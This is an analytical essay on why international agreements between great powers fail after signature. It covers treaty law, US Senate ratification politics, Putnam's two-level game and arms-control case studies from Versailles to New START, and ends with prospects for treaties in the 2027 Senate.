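# Why agreements between great powers fail after signature, and how to predict whether a deal will hold

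## From signature to performance: the stages of an agreement

In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty capping their long-range nuclear weapons. Neither country ratified it, but both largely kept to its limits until 1986. The Soviet Union was also a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons and became binding law in 1975, yet it ran a vast secret germ-weapons programme into the early 1990s.

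An international agreement is a promise between governments about what each will or will not do. Great powers have used such agreements to cap arsenals, ban weapons, settle borders and open trade. An agreement takes effect in stages and can fail at any of them. A legislature can withhold approval, a government can cheat, or a new leader can withdraw.

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the common rules for these stages. Russia and China are parties to it. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a guide for the US Congress, explains that American courts and the executive branch still generally treat the convention as a statement of customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states consistently follow them out of a sense of obligation. But it also cites the lawyer Stephen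 Rademaker, who told senators in 2016 that the Senate believed the convention departs from customary law in important respects.

### Negotiation and signature

Negotiators first agree on a text, which can take years. The SALT II talks opened under Richard Nixon in November 1972 and ended under Jimmy Carter in June 1979, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website. Once the delegates settle the wording, they authenticate it, usually by signing or initialling it, and after that no government can change the text on its own.

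An agreement's text determines what a signature commits a state to. Some agreements, including most routine two-country treaties, bind on signature alone, which the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* calls "definitive signature". Arms treaties and other politically important agreements usually make signature subject to ratification, a later act by which the state declares itself bound. Signing one of these agreements confirms the text and signals that the government intends to continue the process, but does not yet oblige it to perform.

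Signing a treaty subject to ratification creates one duty. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, the state must refrain from acts that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty until it makes clear that it will not become a party. A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided that this is not unduly delayed.

This obligation is much narrower than compliance. Suppose a treaty would require two countries to cut down to 1,000 missiles each within three years of its entry into force. A signatory that still has 1,500 missiles the day after signing is doing nothing wrong. Building ten more is probably acceptable too, since it could scrap them later. Giving 500 missiles to an ally outside the treaty, where no limit would apply to them, looks much more like defeating the treaty's purpose. The convention contains no test for where the line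 falls.

The major powers have come closest to agreeing on nuclear testing. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and has never entered into force. Yet in September 2016 China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly stated that a nuclear test explosion would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, a statement the UN Security Council noted in *Resolution 2310 (2016)* (2016). Testing is an easy case because the treaty has one central prohibition and nobody can undo a test. The Council also stressed that voluntary pauses in testing lack the permanent and binding effect the treaty would have once in force.

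A signatory can easily end its Article 18 duty. In May 2002 the United States did so with one short letter telling the UN Secretary-General that it did not intend to become a party to the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, which it had signed sixteen months earlier.

### Domestic approval, ratification and entry into force

After signature, each government seeks the approval its constitution requires. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) describes the process in the United States. The president sends the treaty to the Senate, where the Committee on Foreign Relations can report it to the full chamber or take no action. Unlike a bill, a treaty does not lapse when a two-year Congress ends; it goes back to the committee and can stay there indefinitely. If it reaches the floor, senators vote on a resolution giving their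 "advice and consent", which needs two-thirds of those present. The president then decides whether to ratify the treaty and can still decline after the Senate has consented.

Senators can also attach conditions, which the president must accept to ratify the treaty. Some only record how the United States interprets a clause. A reservation changes the country's obligations, so the other side must accept it too, and this can reopen negotiations.

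In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties, and in Russia, both houses of parliament pass a ratification law. Neither legislature has obstructed the leadership much in recent years, though the Russian parliament did in the 1990s.

Ratification itself takes place between states. Two countries normally exchange signed documents declaring themselves bound. In a treaty with many parties, each deposits its document with an agreed custodian, often the UN Secretary-General. The treaty then enters into force when the conditions in its text are met. If the text sets no conditions, the default under the Vienna Convention is that the treaty enters into force once every negotiating state has consented to be bound.

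Drafters can make these conditions very hard to satisfy. The test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. By September 2016, 166 countries had ratified it, including only 36 of the 44, and Russia has since withdrawn its ratification. Governments that do not want to wait can agree to apply a treaty provisionally, but any of them can normally stop by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

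### Performance and exit

Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires each party to perform it in good faith, and Article 27 bars parties from using domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. If a treaty in force required the United States to dismantle missiles and Congress refused to pay for the work, the country would still be in violation. Performance is mostly routine work, in which officials scrap equipment, exchange data, host inspectors and write regulations. Each side also checks what it can of the other's conduct, by satellite or on the ground, a process called verification.

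An agreement can end on a date fixed in its text, by the consent of all its parties, or for one party through withdrawal. Most major arms treaties have a withdrawal clause with a notice period. If a treaty has no such clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that a party cannot leave, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to. Unlike a violation, withdrawal under a clause is lawful, but the other country loses the treaty's limits on its rival either way. For that country, the main difference may be how much warning it gets.

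Some agreements end quietly, by expiring. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep observing the treaty's central limits informally. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the United States had not responded to the offer by that date.

### Treaties, executive agreements and political commitments

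Many agreements skip some of these stages. Lawyers also use the word "treaty" in two senses. In international law, it means any written agreement between states that international law governs, whatever its title. In American usage, it means only an agreement that has gone through the Senate's two-thirds vote. The American sense is more useful for asking how a deal might fail, because many fail at that vote.

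An executive agreement binds the United States internationally just as firmly, but the president concludes it without that vote. Mulligan cites estimates that more than 90 percent of American international agreements take this form. Some rest on ordinary legislation passed by both houses of Congress. One example is the 1972 SALT I Interim Agreement, a five-year cap on nuclear missile launchers. Others rest on an earlier treaty. A "sole" executive agreement, such as the 1973 agreement ending American participation in the Vietnam War, rests only on the president's constitutional powers.

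A political commitment is a promise that governments do not intend to be legally binding. The Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 countries made pledges on borders, human rights and military transparency, are the standard example. A government that breaks such a promise may face serious consequences, but it does not violate international law by doing so.

A document's title is a poor guide to its form. Many "declarations" are only statements of aspiration, but the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a binding treaty under international law. Whether an agreement is binding depends on what the parties intended. Under State Department rules, an agreement is presumed binding unless there is clear evidence otherwise.

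The legal form also affects how easily a later government can withdraw. Mulligan writes that it is generally accepted that a U.S. president can end alone any commitment a president could make alone, including sole executive agreements and political commitments. Senate approval gives a treaty only limited legal protection from a change of president, because the Constitution does not specify who can end a treaty, and presidents have withdrawn from several without asking the Senate.

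### Enforcement without a court or police

Inside a country, a court can order someone to perform a contract, and officials can seize their property if they refuse. No institution can do this to a great power. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if both have consented to its jurisdiction. Russia and China have never given general consent, and the United States withdrew its own during a case that Nicaragua had brought over American support for armed rebels there. The court ruled for Nicaragua in June 1986. Under the UN Charter, a state that wins a judgment can ask the Security Council to enforce it. Nicaragua did, and the United States vetoed the resolution that October.

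China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold this veto, so the Council cannot act against any of them unless that country allows it. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, complaints about a breach go to the Council, where the Soviet Union could have blocked any finding against itself.

Great powers enforce an agreement by trying to ensure that a violation would leave the violator worse off. The other parties can stop meeting their own obligations, impose sanctions, or refuse the next deal. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a hypothetical cap on the computing power used to train AI systems, signed by the NATO countries and China. Finke assumes that the great powers would face only minor material pressure to comply, and that their main reason to do so would be the damage a violation would do to their reputation.

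That seems to understate the effect of reciprocity. If one side breaks a cap, the other can too, and a government that signed to restrain its rival then loses that restraint. This threat deters a violation only if the other side would find out in time to respond and the potential violator still wants its rival restrained.

### Legal force and actual conduct

Since nobody can compel performance, a treaty's legal status and its parties' behaviour can come apart in either direction.

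| | The parties largely kept to its main limits | At least one party did not keep to its main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **In force** | New START, 2011–2026 | Biological Weapons Convention, from 1975 |
| **Not in force** | SALT II, 1979–1986 | START II, signed 1993 |

START II would have banned land-based missiles carrying several warheads each. It never took effect, so Russia did not violate it by keeping such missiles.

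Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, which ended the exchange of data, but said it would stay within the treaty's numerical limits. In its compliance report for 2024, the United States judged that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of that year (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*).

The table leaves out whether an agreement achieves its purpose, which is separate from whether it is in force and whether its parties observe it. The SALT I Interim Agreement was in force, and the two countries broadly respected its cap on launchers. But they also fitted more warheads to each missile, so the number of warheads aimed at each country rose steeply under an agreement meant to restrain the arms race. The test-ban treaty has not entered into force, yet in the twenty years after it opened for signature, only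 India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out declared nuclear tests, and none of them had signed it. It is hard to say how much of that restraint the treaty caused, since a government may comply simply because it does not want to test.

A forecast has to predict one of these outcomes, and conduct is the most practical choice. An agreement *holds* up to a given date if its parties are still observing its main limits on that date, whatever its legal status. By this standard, SALT II held until 1986, although Washington was by then accusing Moscow of violations, and the Biological Weapons Convention failed to hold while fully in force. An agreement still holds if a party exceeds a limit slightly or briefly, but it fails if a party lawfully withdraws and then exceeds the old limits.

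The definition can still be hard to apply. A week after New START expired, the Associated Press (2026) reported that Russia would observe the old limits as long as it saw the United States doing the same. In November 2026 the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military bloc of Russia and other former Soviet states, regretted that Moscow's proposal to preserve the status quo had not been taken up, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START Not Implemented* (2026). Whether the limits still hold depends on how many warheads each country has deployed, and neither country's inspectors now have the right to count the other's.

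## How the US Senate blocks treaties a president has signed

Most treaties that fail in the US Senate never come to a vote. Just over a third of the senators can reject a treaty, but one committee chair can usually stop it sooner by leaving it off the agenda.

### The route to a vote

A president has no deadline for submitting a signed treaty to the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001) notes that years can pass between signature and submission, and that presidents have never submitted some treaties at all. The Senate refers every treaty it receives to the Committee on Foreign Relations, except reciprocal trade agreements.

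The Senate Foreign Relations Committee usually takes up a treaty within a year or two, holds a hearing and writes a report. It can recommend approval or rejection, or send the treaty to the full Senate without a recommendation. If a Congress ends before the final vote, the committee has to report the treaty again.

The majority leader then decides whether and when the full Senate considers the treaty. Senators can debate it at length, and ending the debate against opposition normally takes 60 votes. They can also amend the text or attach reservations, and each change needs only a simple majority, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2026 guide to the procedure. The final vote requires a two-thirds majority. If all 100 senators take part, approval needs 67 votes, so 34 senators can block the treaty.

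A treaty that doesn't get enough votes normally returns to the committee, which can report it again years later. If the Senate approves a treaty with conditions the president dislikes, the president can renegotiate it, resubmit it or drop it. Tax treaties that the United States signed with Thailand in 1965 and Brazil in 1967 never took effect because the Senate had approved them with reservations that the president or the other government would not accept.

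Approving a treaty takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but amending one takes only a simple majority. A hostile majority can therefore also block a treaty by amending it until its supporters, or the foreign government, no longer want it. Senators from slave states did this in the 1820s to a treaty with Britain against the slave trade, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Article II*, a history of the treaty power.

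### How often treaties fail

By 1999 the Senate had approved 1,523 treaties and rejected 21, according to the National Archives' *Panama Canal Treaty*. It had therefore rejected 1.4 percent of the treaties it decided.

In The Wall Street Journal's *Congress Can Rewrite the Iran Deal* (2015), the law professor Orde Kittrie counted 22 treaties that the Senate voted down and at least 108 more that it permanently blocked by refusing to vote. Kittrie took the second number from Congressional Research Service reports of 1987 and 2001, so it covers roughly the same period as the 1999 count. Together, 21 rejections and 108 blocked treaties against 1,523 approvals imply a failure rate of about 8 percent, and refusal to vote caused more than four in five of those failures.

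The extra rejection in the later tally is probably the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which fell short of the required two-thirds in December 2012, with 61 votes for and 38 against. But the totals depend on what counts as a rejection. The Congressional Research Service's 2001 study lists only three definitive rejections after the Treaty of Versailles, all by 1935. It treats several later defeats separately because the Senate kept those treaties technically pending through a motion to reconsider. The Senate can later approve such a treaty, as it did in 1998 with one of two airline liability protocols it had voted down in 1983.

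The Senate does not appear to have voted down any treaty since 2012, so the total it has rejected is probably still 22 at the end of 2026. The number of blocked treaties is harder to update because a treaty stuck in committee may still get a vote. The oldest of these, an international convention on the right to form trade unions, has been in committee since 1949. Roll Call's *The Senate's treaty oversight has atrophied just as it's needed most* reports that the political scientist Jeffrey Peake studied agreements made under George W. Bush and Barack Obama and found that most of the treaties sent to the Senate sat without a committee or floor vote.

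Senators have practical reasons to leave a treaty in committee rather than vote it down. A public defeat embarrasses the negotiators and strains relations with the other country, while inaction spares senators a difficult vote. It is therefore usually better to forecast whether the Senate will approve a treaty within three years than whether it will reject it, because inaction then counts as failure.

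These totals also mix arms treaties with hundreds of routine agreements on tax, extradition and fisheries. Woolf (2015), in *Renegotiating Arms Control Agreements*, looked only at the roughly 20 agreements of the previous 60 years that limited American weapons or military activities. The Senate rejected one, the nuclear test ban. On three others it held no vote at a time when it would probably have said no:

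- **SALT II** never came to a vote.
- **The Chemical Weapons Convention** lost its planned vote in September 1996, when supporters were unsure of their numbers. It passed seven months later by 74 to 26, with nearly 30 conditions.
- **The Threshold Test Ban Treaty**, signed in 1974, capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests from a distance. They approved the treaty only in 1990, after the two countries had agreed on better verification.

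So about one in five ran into serious trouble in the Senate, and about one in ten never got through. The rate for formal treaties must be somewhat higher, because a few of the 20 did not need a two-thirds vote. The sample is small, but it is a much closer match for a contested security deal than the 1.4 percent figure.

These counts all leave out treaties that presidents never submitted to the Senate and deals that they put in another legal form to avoid it. In July 2015 a House committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the nuclear agreement with Iran was not a treaty. He answered, "because you can't pass a treaty anymore" (Groves 2015, *What John Kerry Gets Wrong About the Senate*).

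### Putnam's two-level game

The political scientist Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) offers the standard framework for explaining why a president would sign a treaty that the Senate will not approve. It describes a negotiator as playing at two tables at once, bargaining with other governments over a text at one and with the people at home whose approval is needed at the other.

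Putnam's central concept is the *win-set*, all the agreements that would win a yes-or-no vote at home. Two governments can reach a deal that survives ratification only if their win-sets overlap.

Suppose the United States and another country are negotiating an equal cap on missiles, and more sceptical senators want a higher cap. If the senators are ranked from least to most sceptical, the 51st would accept any cap of 1,000 or more, and the 67th any cap of 1,200 or more. The other government wants deep cuts and cannot accept a cap above 1,100. If the Senate decided by simple majority, any cap between 1,000 and 1,100 would pass in both countries. Under the two-thirds rule, no cap would pass in both, although the two leaders might still sign a treaty at 1,050.

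A president who signs anyway is likely to end up in what Putnam called *involuntary defection*, in which a leader who meant to keep a promise cannot because ratification fails. In voluntary defection, a government breaks its word because it would rather not comply. The other country loses the deal either way, and it often cannot tell which kind of defection occurred, since a president who no longer wants an agreement can blame the Senate.

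A small win-set can also help a negotiator, who may get a better offer by credibly saying "my legislature will never accept that." But it makes failure more likely, and Putnam thought that for this reason the American separation of powers made other countries warier of dealing with Washington.

The theory is easier to apply after a ratification vote than before one. Negotiators can't observe a win-set (the range of deals that could be ratified at home) until the votes are counted, and they misjudge their own as well as each other's. The theory also has to account for a leader's own preferences. A deal can be acceptable to two-thirds of the Senate and still fail because the president rejects those terms, which is roughly what happened to the Treaty of Versailles.

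### Versailles, 1919–1920

The Treaty of Versailles ended the First World War with Germany and created the League of Nations to prevent another war. President Woodrow Wilson, a Democrat, negotiated it in person and took no senators with him. The Allies and Germany signed it on 28 June 1919.

Republicans held 49 of the Senate's 96 seats. Their leader, Henry Cabot Lodge, also chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. About a dozen senators, nicknamed the "irreconcilables", opposed the treaty in any form. Most other Republicans would accept it with changes, and most Democrats wanted it as it stood.

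Lodge responded with fourteen reservations, which the Senate adopted by simple majority. The most important concerned Article X of the League's covenant, which required members to protect each other's territory and independence against outside attack. Lodge's reservation freed the United States from this obligation unless Congress accepted it in a particular case. Another reservation let the United States alone decide whether it had met its obligations before leaving the League. A third kept the Monroe Doctrine, the US claim to a special role in the Americas, outside the League's authority.

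Wilson refused to accept the reservations. He thought the one on Article X gutted the League, and on the eve of the vote he urged Democrats to vote against the version of the treaty that included them. On 19 November 1919 Democrats and irreconcilables together defeated that version, 39 to 55. The Senate then defeated the treaty without reservations, 38 to 53.

The Senate voted again on 19 March 1920, with slightly different reservations. This time 21 Democrats broke with Wilson, and the vote was 49 to 35, seven short of the 56 needed for approval. Of the 35 opponents, 23 were Democrats, most of whom had supported the original text. The other 12 wanted no treaty at all. About 72 of the 84 senators voting were therefore willing to join the League on one set of terms or the other, but Wilson and Lodge would not agree on which.

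Much of this was foreseeable in June 1919. Republicans had won the Senate the previous November. In March, 37 senators and senators-elect had signed a public statement that the League covenant was unacceptable as it stood, and 33 votes were enough to block a treaty. Wilson went back to Paris and won some revisions, but Article X stayed. An observer could therefore have predicted with some confidence that the Senate would not approve the treaty unamended. Whether Wilson would accept amendments was much less clear. Presidents usually accept the Senate's conditions, and nobody could have predicted the stroke that incapacitated Wilson in October. A forecast of even odds on American membership in the League would have been defensible on the day of signature.

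### The test ban, 1996–1999

President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. It stayed in committee for two years. Jesse Helms, the Republican chair, would not hold hearings on it until Clinton submitted two other agreements that Helms hoped to defeat, including the Kyoto Protocol.

Democrats spent the summer of 1999 demanding action on the treaty and threatened to hold up other business. Meanwhile, Republican opponents quietly counted votes and found they had well over the 34 needed to block it. At the end of September the majority leader, Trent Lott, abruptly offered a vote within two weeks. Democrats accepted before they realized how far behind they were.

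Opponents argued that small secret tests might escape detection, and that the United States might one day need to test its ageing warheads to be sure they worked. Supporters replied that the treaty would add a global network of monitoring stations and allow on-site inspections, and that the country had already stopped testing in 1992. Neither side had much time to persuade anyone. Clinton asked for a postponement and 62 senators signed a letter supporting one, but the Senate had set its timetable by unanimous consent, so a few determined opponents could block any change.

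On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 48 votes to 51, with four Republicans voting for it. The treaty needed 66 of the 99 yes-or-no votes and did not get even a simple majority. Because it cannot enter into force without American ratification, the vote also kept it from binding any other country.

This is close to a pure case of involuntary defection, since Clinton wanted the treaty but could not get the Senate to approve it. The failed ratification also changed US conduct less than one might expect, as the United States carried out no nuclear test explosions for at least 25 years after the vote.

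When President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996, the clues to its fate in the Senate were weaker than in 1919. Democrats held 47 seats, so the treaty would need 20 Republican votes. That same month, supporters of the Chemical Weapons Convention had pulled it from the Senate floor for lack of votes. But in January the same Senate had approved START II, a major nuclear treaty with Russia, by 87 to 4, and the Chemical Weapons Convention passed the following spring with 29 Republican votes. A careful forecaster would have expected a long delay and perhaps a narrow result. By the summer of 1999, a private list of Republican "no" votes was better evidence, but the White House did not have it.

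### Kyoto, 1997–2001

The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrialised countries. On 25 July 1997, while negotiations were still under way, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-producing West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. Senators declared that the United States should not sign any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or any that limited developed countries' emissions unless developing countries took on commitments in the same period.

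The resolution had no legal force. In Putnam's terms, senators were announcing the limits of the American win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified at home. Some who favoured a climate treaty voted for the resolution because they thought it would strengthen the US negotiating position. Developing countries did not change their position. The protocol that delegates adopted in Kyoto that December required the United States to cut its emissions to 7 percent below their 1990 level by 2008–2012, but required no cuts from China or India.

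The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway in November 1998, but said it would not submit the treaty to the Senate until important developing countries agreed to participate meaningfully. They never did. According to Annenberg Classroom, Clinton withheld the treaty "sensing no chance of passage". George W. Bush abandoned it in March 2001. American emissions remained above their 1990 level throughout the years the target would have applied.

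Of the three treaties, this one's failure was by far the easiest to predict. An observer in November 1998 could have compared the protocol with the resolution and seen that it failed the first condition. Some of the 95 senators who voted for the resolution would probably have supported an actual treaty in the end, but the protocol needed 67 votes and had no apparent way to get them. Signing still kept the United States in the talks on how the protocol would work, and it let Clinton show support for a climate agreement without immediate legal consequences. Because there can be reasons like these to sign, a signature is weak evidence that a president expects ratification.

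Kyoto appears in neither the 22 rejections nor the 108 blocked treaties, because the Senate never received it.

### Sixty-seven votes in 2027

The next Senate takes office in January 2027. Democrats gained nine seats in the November 2026 elections, giving them a caucus of 56, as Altimari and Lesniewski (2026) report in *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*. Republicans will hold the other 44 seats, and Donald Trump, a Republican, would sign any treaties until January 2029.

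A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. All 56 members of the Democratic caucus, including two independents, would need 11 Republicans to join them. Stevenson (2026), in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, does the same calculation for overriding a presidential veto, which also takes two-thirds. All 44 Republicans, the president's party, would need 23 Democrats. Either party can therefore block a treaty alone. Every three absences lower the requirement by two, so a treaty would need 65 votes if 97 senators voted.

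Past votes give some idea of how hard it is to win over 23 senators from the other party. The table assumes that all 100 senators vote and that everyone in the president's party supports the treaty.

| Treaty and vote | Seats held by the president's party | Votes needed from the other party | Votes it got from the other party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INF Treaty, banning US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, 1988 (93–5) | 46 | 21 | At least 47 |
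| START I, cutting long-range nuclear forces, 1992 (93–6) | 43 | 24 | At least 50 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 (74–26) | 45 | 22 | 29 |
| Test ban, 1999 (48–51) | 45 | 22 | 4 |
| New START, 2010 (71–26) | 58 | 9 | 13 |
| Disabilities convention, 2012 (61–38) | 53 | 14 | 8 |
| Kigali Amendment, phasing down certain refrigerants, 2022 (69–27) | 50 | 17 | 21 |
| Any treaty Trump signs, from January 2027 | 44 | 23 | Not yet known |

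The two treaties at the top are the closest match for 2027. In both cases, a Republican president needed approval from a Democratic Senate and got it easily. Republican presidents may have an advantage because their own party tends to follow them and Democrats have generally favoured arms control whoever negotiates it. The Reagan administration also had help from a bipartisan group of senators who observed the INF talks.

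The two votes are limited evidence because they are more than thirty years old, and no Democratic Senate has voted on a Republican president's arms-reduction treaty since. No treaty in the table after 1997 won more than 21 votes from the other party, and Trump would need 23. The table also leaves out every treaty that never reached the floor, so it makes the Senate look more willing to approve treaties than it is.

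Democrats will control what reaches the Senate floor. Chris Coons of Delaware is set to chair the Foreign Relations Committee, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026), and Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer as majority leader on 1 December, ABC News reported in *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). With 56 votes, Democrats could attach reservations without Republican support, though they would need four Republicans to end a filibuster. Trump could then have to choose, as Wilson did, between a treaty on Democrats' terms and no treaty.

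Timing also matters. The Senate that convenes in January 2027 will have 19 new members, the largest class in almost five decades, according to CBS News' *Meet the 19 new senators set to be sworn in* (2026). A treaty signed in December 2026 would go before many senators who had not been consulted about it. One signed in late 2027 could easily spend a year or more in committee and reach the floor after the November 2028 elections, when both the Senate and the presidency may change again.

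On the day a treaty is signed, an observer can check whether 34 senators are already on record against its central term. If so, as in 1919 and 1998, that is strong evidence that the Senate will not approve the text as signed. Finding fewer is only mildly reassuring, because senators who are content with a treaty may still hold it back over another issue. Democrats return in January angry about Trump's handling of Ukraine, and Coons has said that those who cut off Ukraine's means of defence "must answer for it", so even a sound arms treaty with Russia would first have to get past that dispute.

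## How ratification stalls when it is tied to other disputes

Diplomats call it *linkage* when a government or legislature makes one agreement depend on something outside it. Legislators may withhold approval to punish the other country for its conduct elsewhere, or to win a concession on another subject. A government may refuse to ratify until another state does, or until a second treaty is ready. Any of these can stall a treaty for years without anyone voting against its terms.

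### SALT II and Afghanistan

Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II on 18 June 1979, and Carter sent it to the Senate four days later. The treaty first ran into trouble over Cuba. At the end of August Frank Church, the Democrat who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, announced that a Soviet brigade was stationed there and said the Senate would not approve the treaty while the brigade remained. The brigade had been in Cuba for years, but Church faced a hard re-election race. The committee recommended the treaty only in November, by 9 votes to 6.

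Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on the SALT II treaty, and the Senate never voted on it. The White House (1980) announced that Carter still thought ratification was in the national interest, but that the invasion had made it "inappropriate at this time".

Until then the administration had opposed tying the treaty to Soviet foreign policy, while many Republicans had demanded it. The Republican leader Howard Baker said with some satisfaction that Carter's team had now "embraced linkage in a lavish way" (Mohr, 1980, *Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway*).

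The invasion of Afghanistan probably ended the treaty's already doubtful chances in the Senate, and it gave Carter a dignified reason not to hold the vote, but how much it mattered is hard to judge. Mohr reports that informal polls of uncommitted senators had shown a serious possibility of defeat even before the crises in Iran and Afghanistan. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty, said in a May 1986 statement that it had been "clearly headed for defeat" (Reagan Library, 1986). Some of Carter's aides still hoped to pass it later in 1980.

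### The Threshold Test Ban, 1974–1990

In July 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty capping underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but ratification first had to wait while the two governments negotiated a second treaty on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. The Soviet Union used such explosions for engineering work such as digging canals, and one above the limit could have served as a weapon test. Both treaties went to the Senate in July 1976.

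Carter tried to negotiate a complete test ban instead, and the Reagan administration doubted that it could verify the 150-kiloton limit. Seismologists estimate the size of an underground explosion from the shock waves it sends through the ground, and the estimate depends on the local rock. The treaty required the two sides to exchange geological data and results from past tests, which would have made these estimates more accurate. But they would exchange the data only on ratification, so the United States was refusing to ratify partly because it lacked data that ratification would have provided.

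The two governments reopened talks in November 1987. The next year, each measured a nuclear test at the other's test site. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits this experiment with leading to ratification. New protocols in June 1990 allowed on-site inspection of any test planned to exceed 35 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty by 98 to 0, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test.

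Only the wait for the companion treaty was linkage. The verification dispute was about the treaty itself, so negotiators could solve it by changing the text. They had no such option with SALT II, because amending a missile treaty would not have removed Soviet troops from Afghanistan.

### START II and missile defence

George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II on 3 January 1993. It would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 long-range warheads and banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. It could not take effect before the earlier START I, which had to wait until December 1994 for Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to ratify it as successors to the Soviet Union. Then Jesse Helms, the new chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, held START II back for months in 1995 in a quarrel over reorganising the State Department. The Senate approved it in January 1996.

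The Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, took four years longer to approve START II. The Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* describes objections to the treaty's substance that had little to do with other disputes. Land-based missiles with multiple warheads were the core of Russia's nuclear force, while the United States kept most of its warheads on submarines. The chair of the Duma's defence committee estimated that Russia would have to build 500 to 700 new single-warhead missiles to reach the treaty's limits, at a cost of $40–50 billion. Yeltsin's ministers replied that Russia would have to retire its ageing missiles anyway, and that only a treaty would make the United States reduce its arsenal too.

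To meet these objections, the two governments agreed in 1997 to extend the deadline for the cuts by five years, to the end of 2007, and to negotiate lower limits once START II was in force. Other disputes then kept interrupting:

- **April 1998:** Yeltsin forced the Duma to accept Sergei Kiriyenko as prime minister. Many deputies retaliated by ignoring Yeltsin's other priorities, and fewer than 50 attended a June briefing on the treaty for which the organisers had expected more than 150.
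- **December 1998:** The Duma postponed its debate after American and British air strikes on Iraq.
- **April 1999:** It cancelled a debate set for 2 April after NATO began bombing Yugoslavia.

Elections in December 1999 weakened the Communists, who had led the opposition, and Yeltsin resigned on the last day of the year. Vladimir Putin then pressed the Duma to approve the treaty, and it did so on 14 April 2000 by 288 votes to 131.

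That approval was conditional. The Federation of American Scientists' *START II*, a translation of the ratification law, shows that Article 9 barred Russia from completing ratification until the United States had ratified the 1997 extension and several other agreements signed with it. Those other agreements clarified the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. *Russia Ratifies START II, Extension Protocol; ABM-Related Agreements Also Approved* (Bleek, 2000) reports that Helms opposed the ABM Treaty itself and had made clear that the Senate would reject the agreements clarifying it. Bill Clinton, who had waited for the Duma to act first, never submitted any of the 1997 agreements. Both legislatures had approved START II, but neither would accept the other's terms, and the treaty never took effect.

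In June 2002 the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. The next day, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by a signatory's duty not to defeat the purpose of START II. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, calls the announcement more symbolic than substantive, since START II had never taken effect and the two presidents had signed a replacement in May.

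The disputes over Iraq, Yugoslavia and Kiriyenko each delayed the treaty for months, though they did not affect how many warheads Russia needed. Missile defence did affect that number, because a missile that releases several warheads is a cheap way to overwhelm interceptors, and START II would have required Russia to give up those missiles. That dispute continued after Yeltsin and the Communist-led Duma had left office. A forecaster should therefore worry more about a linked dispute that changes what the treaty is worth to one side than about one that only worsens relations.

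### The 44 states of the test ban

The 44 states that must ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty before it takes effect are those that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors. By September 2026, 188 countries had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Nine of the 44 are still missing:

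| Position in late 2026 | Required states |
| --- | --- |
| Signed but never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |
| Ratified in 2000, revoked in 2023 | Russia |

Russia had insisted on naming the states that had to ratify the treaty. Lenta.ru's *Посол России раскрыл причину невступления в силу договора о запрете ядерных испытаний* (2026) quotes Grigory Berdennikov, who led the Russian delegation, as saying that Moscow did not want to be bound while the United States and its closest allies were not. The rule protected Russia from that, but it also let any state on the list block the treaty from taking effect.

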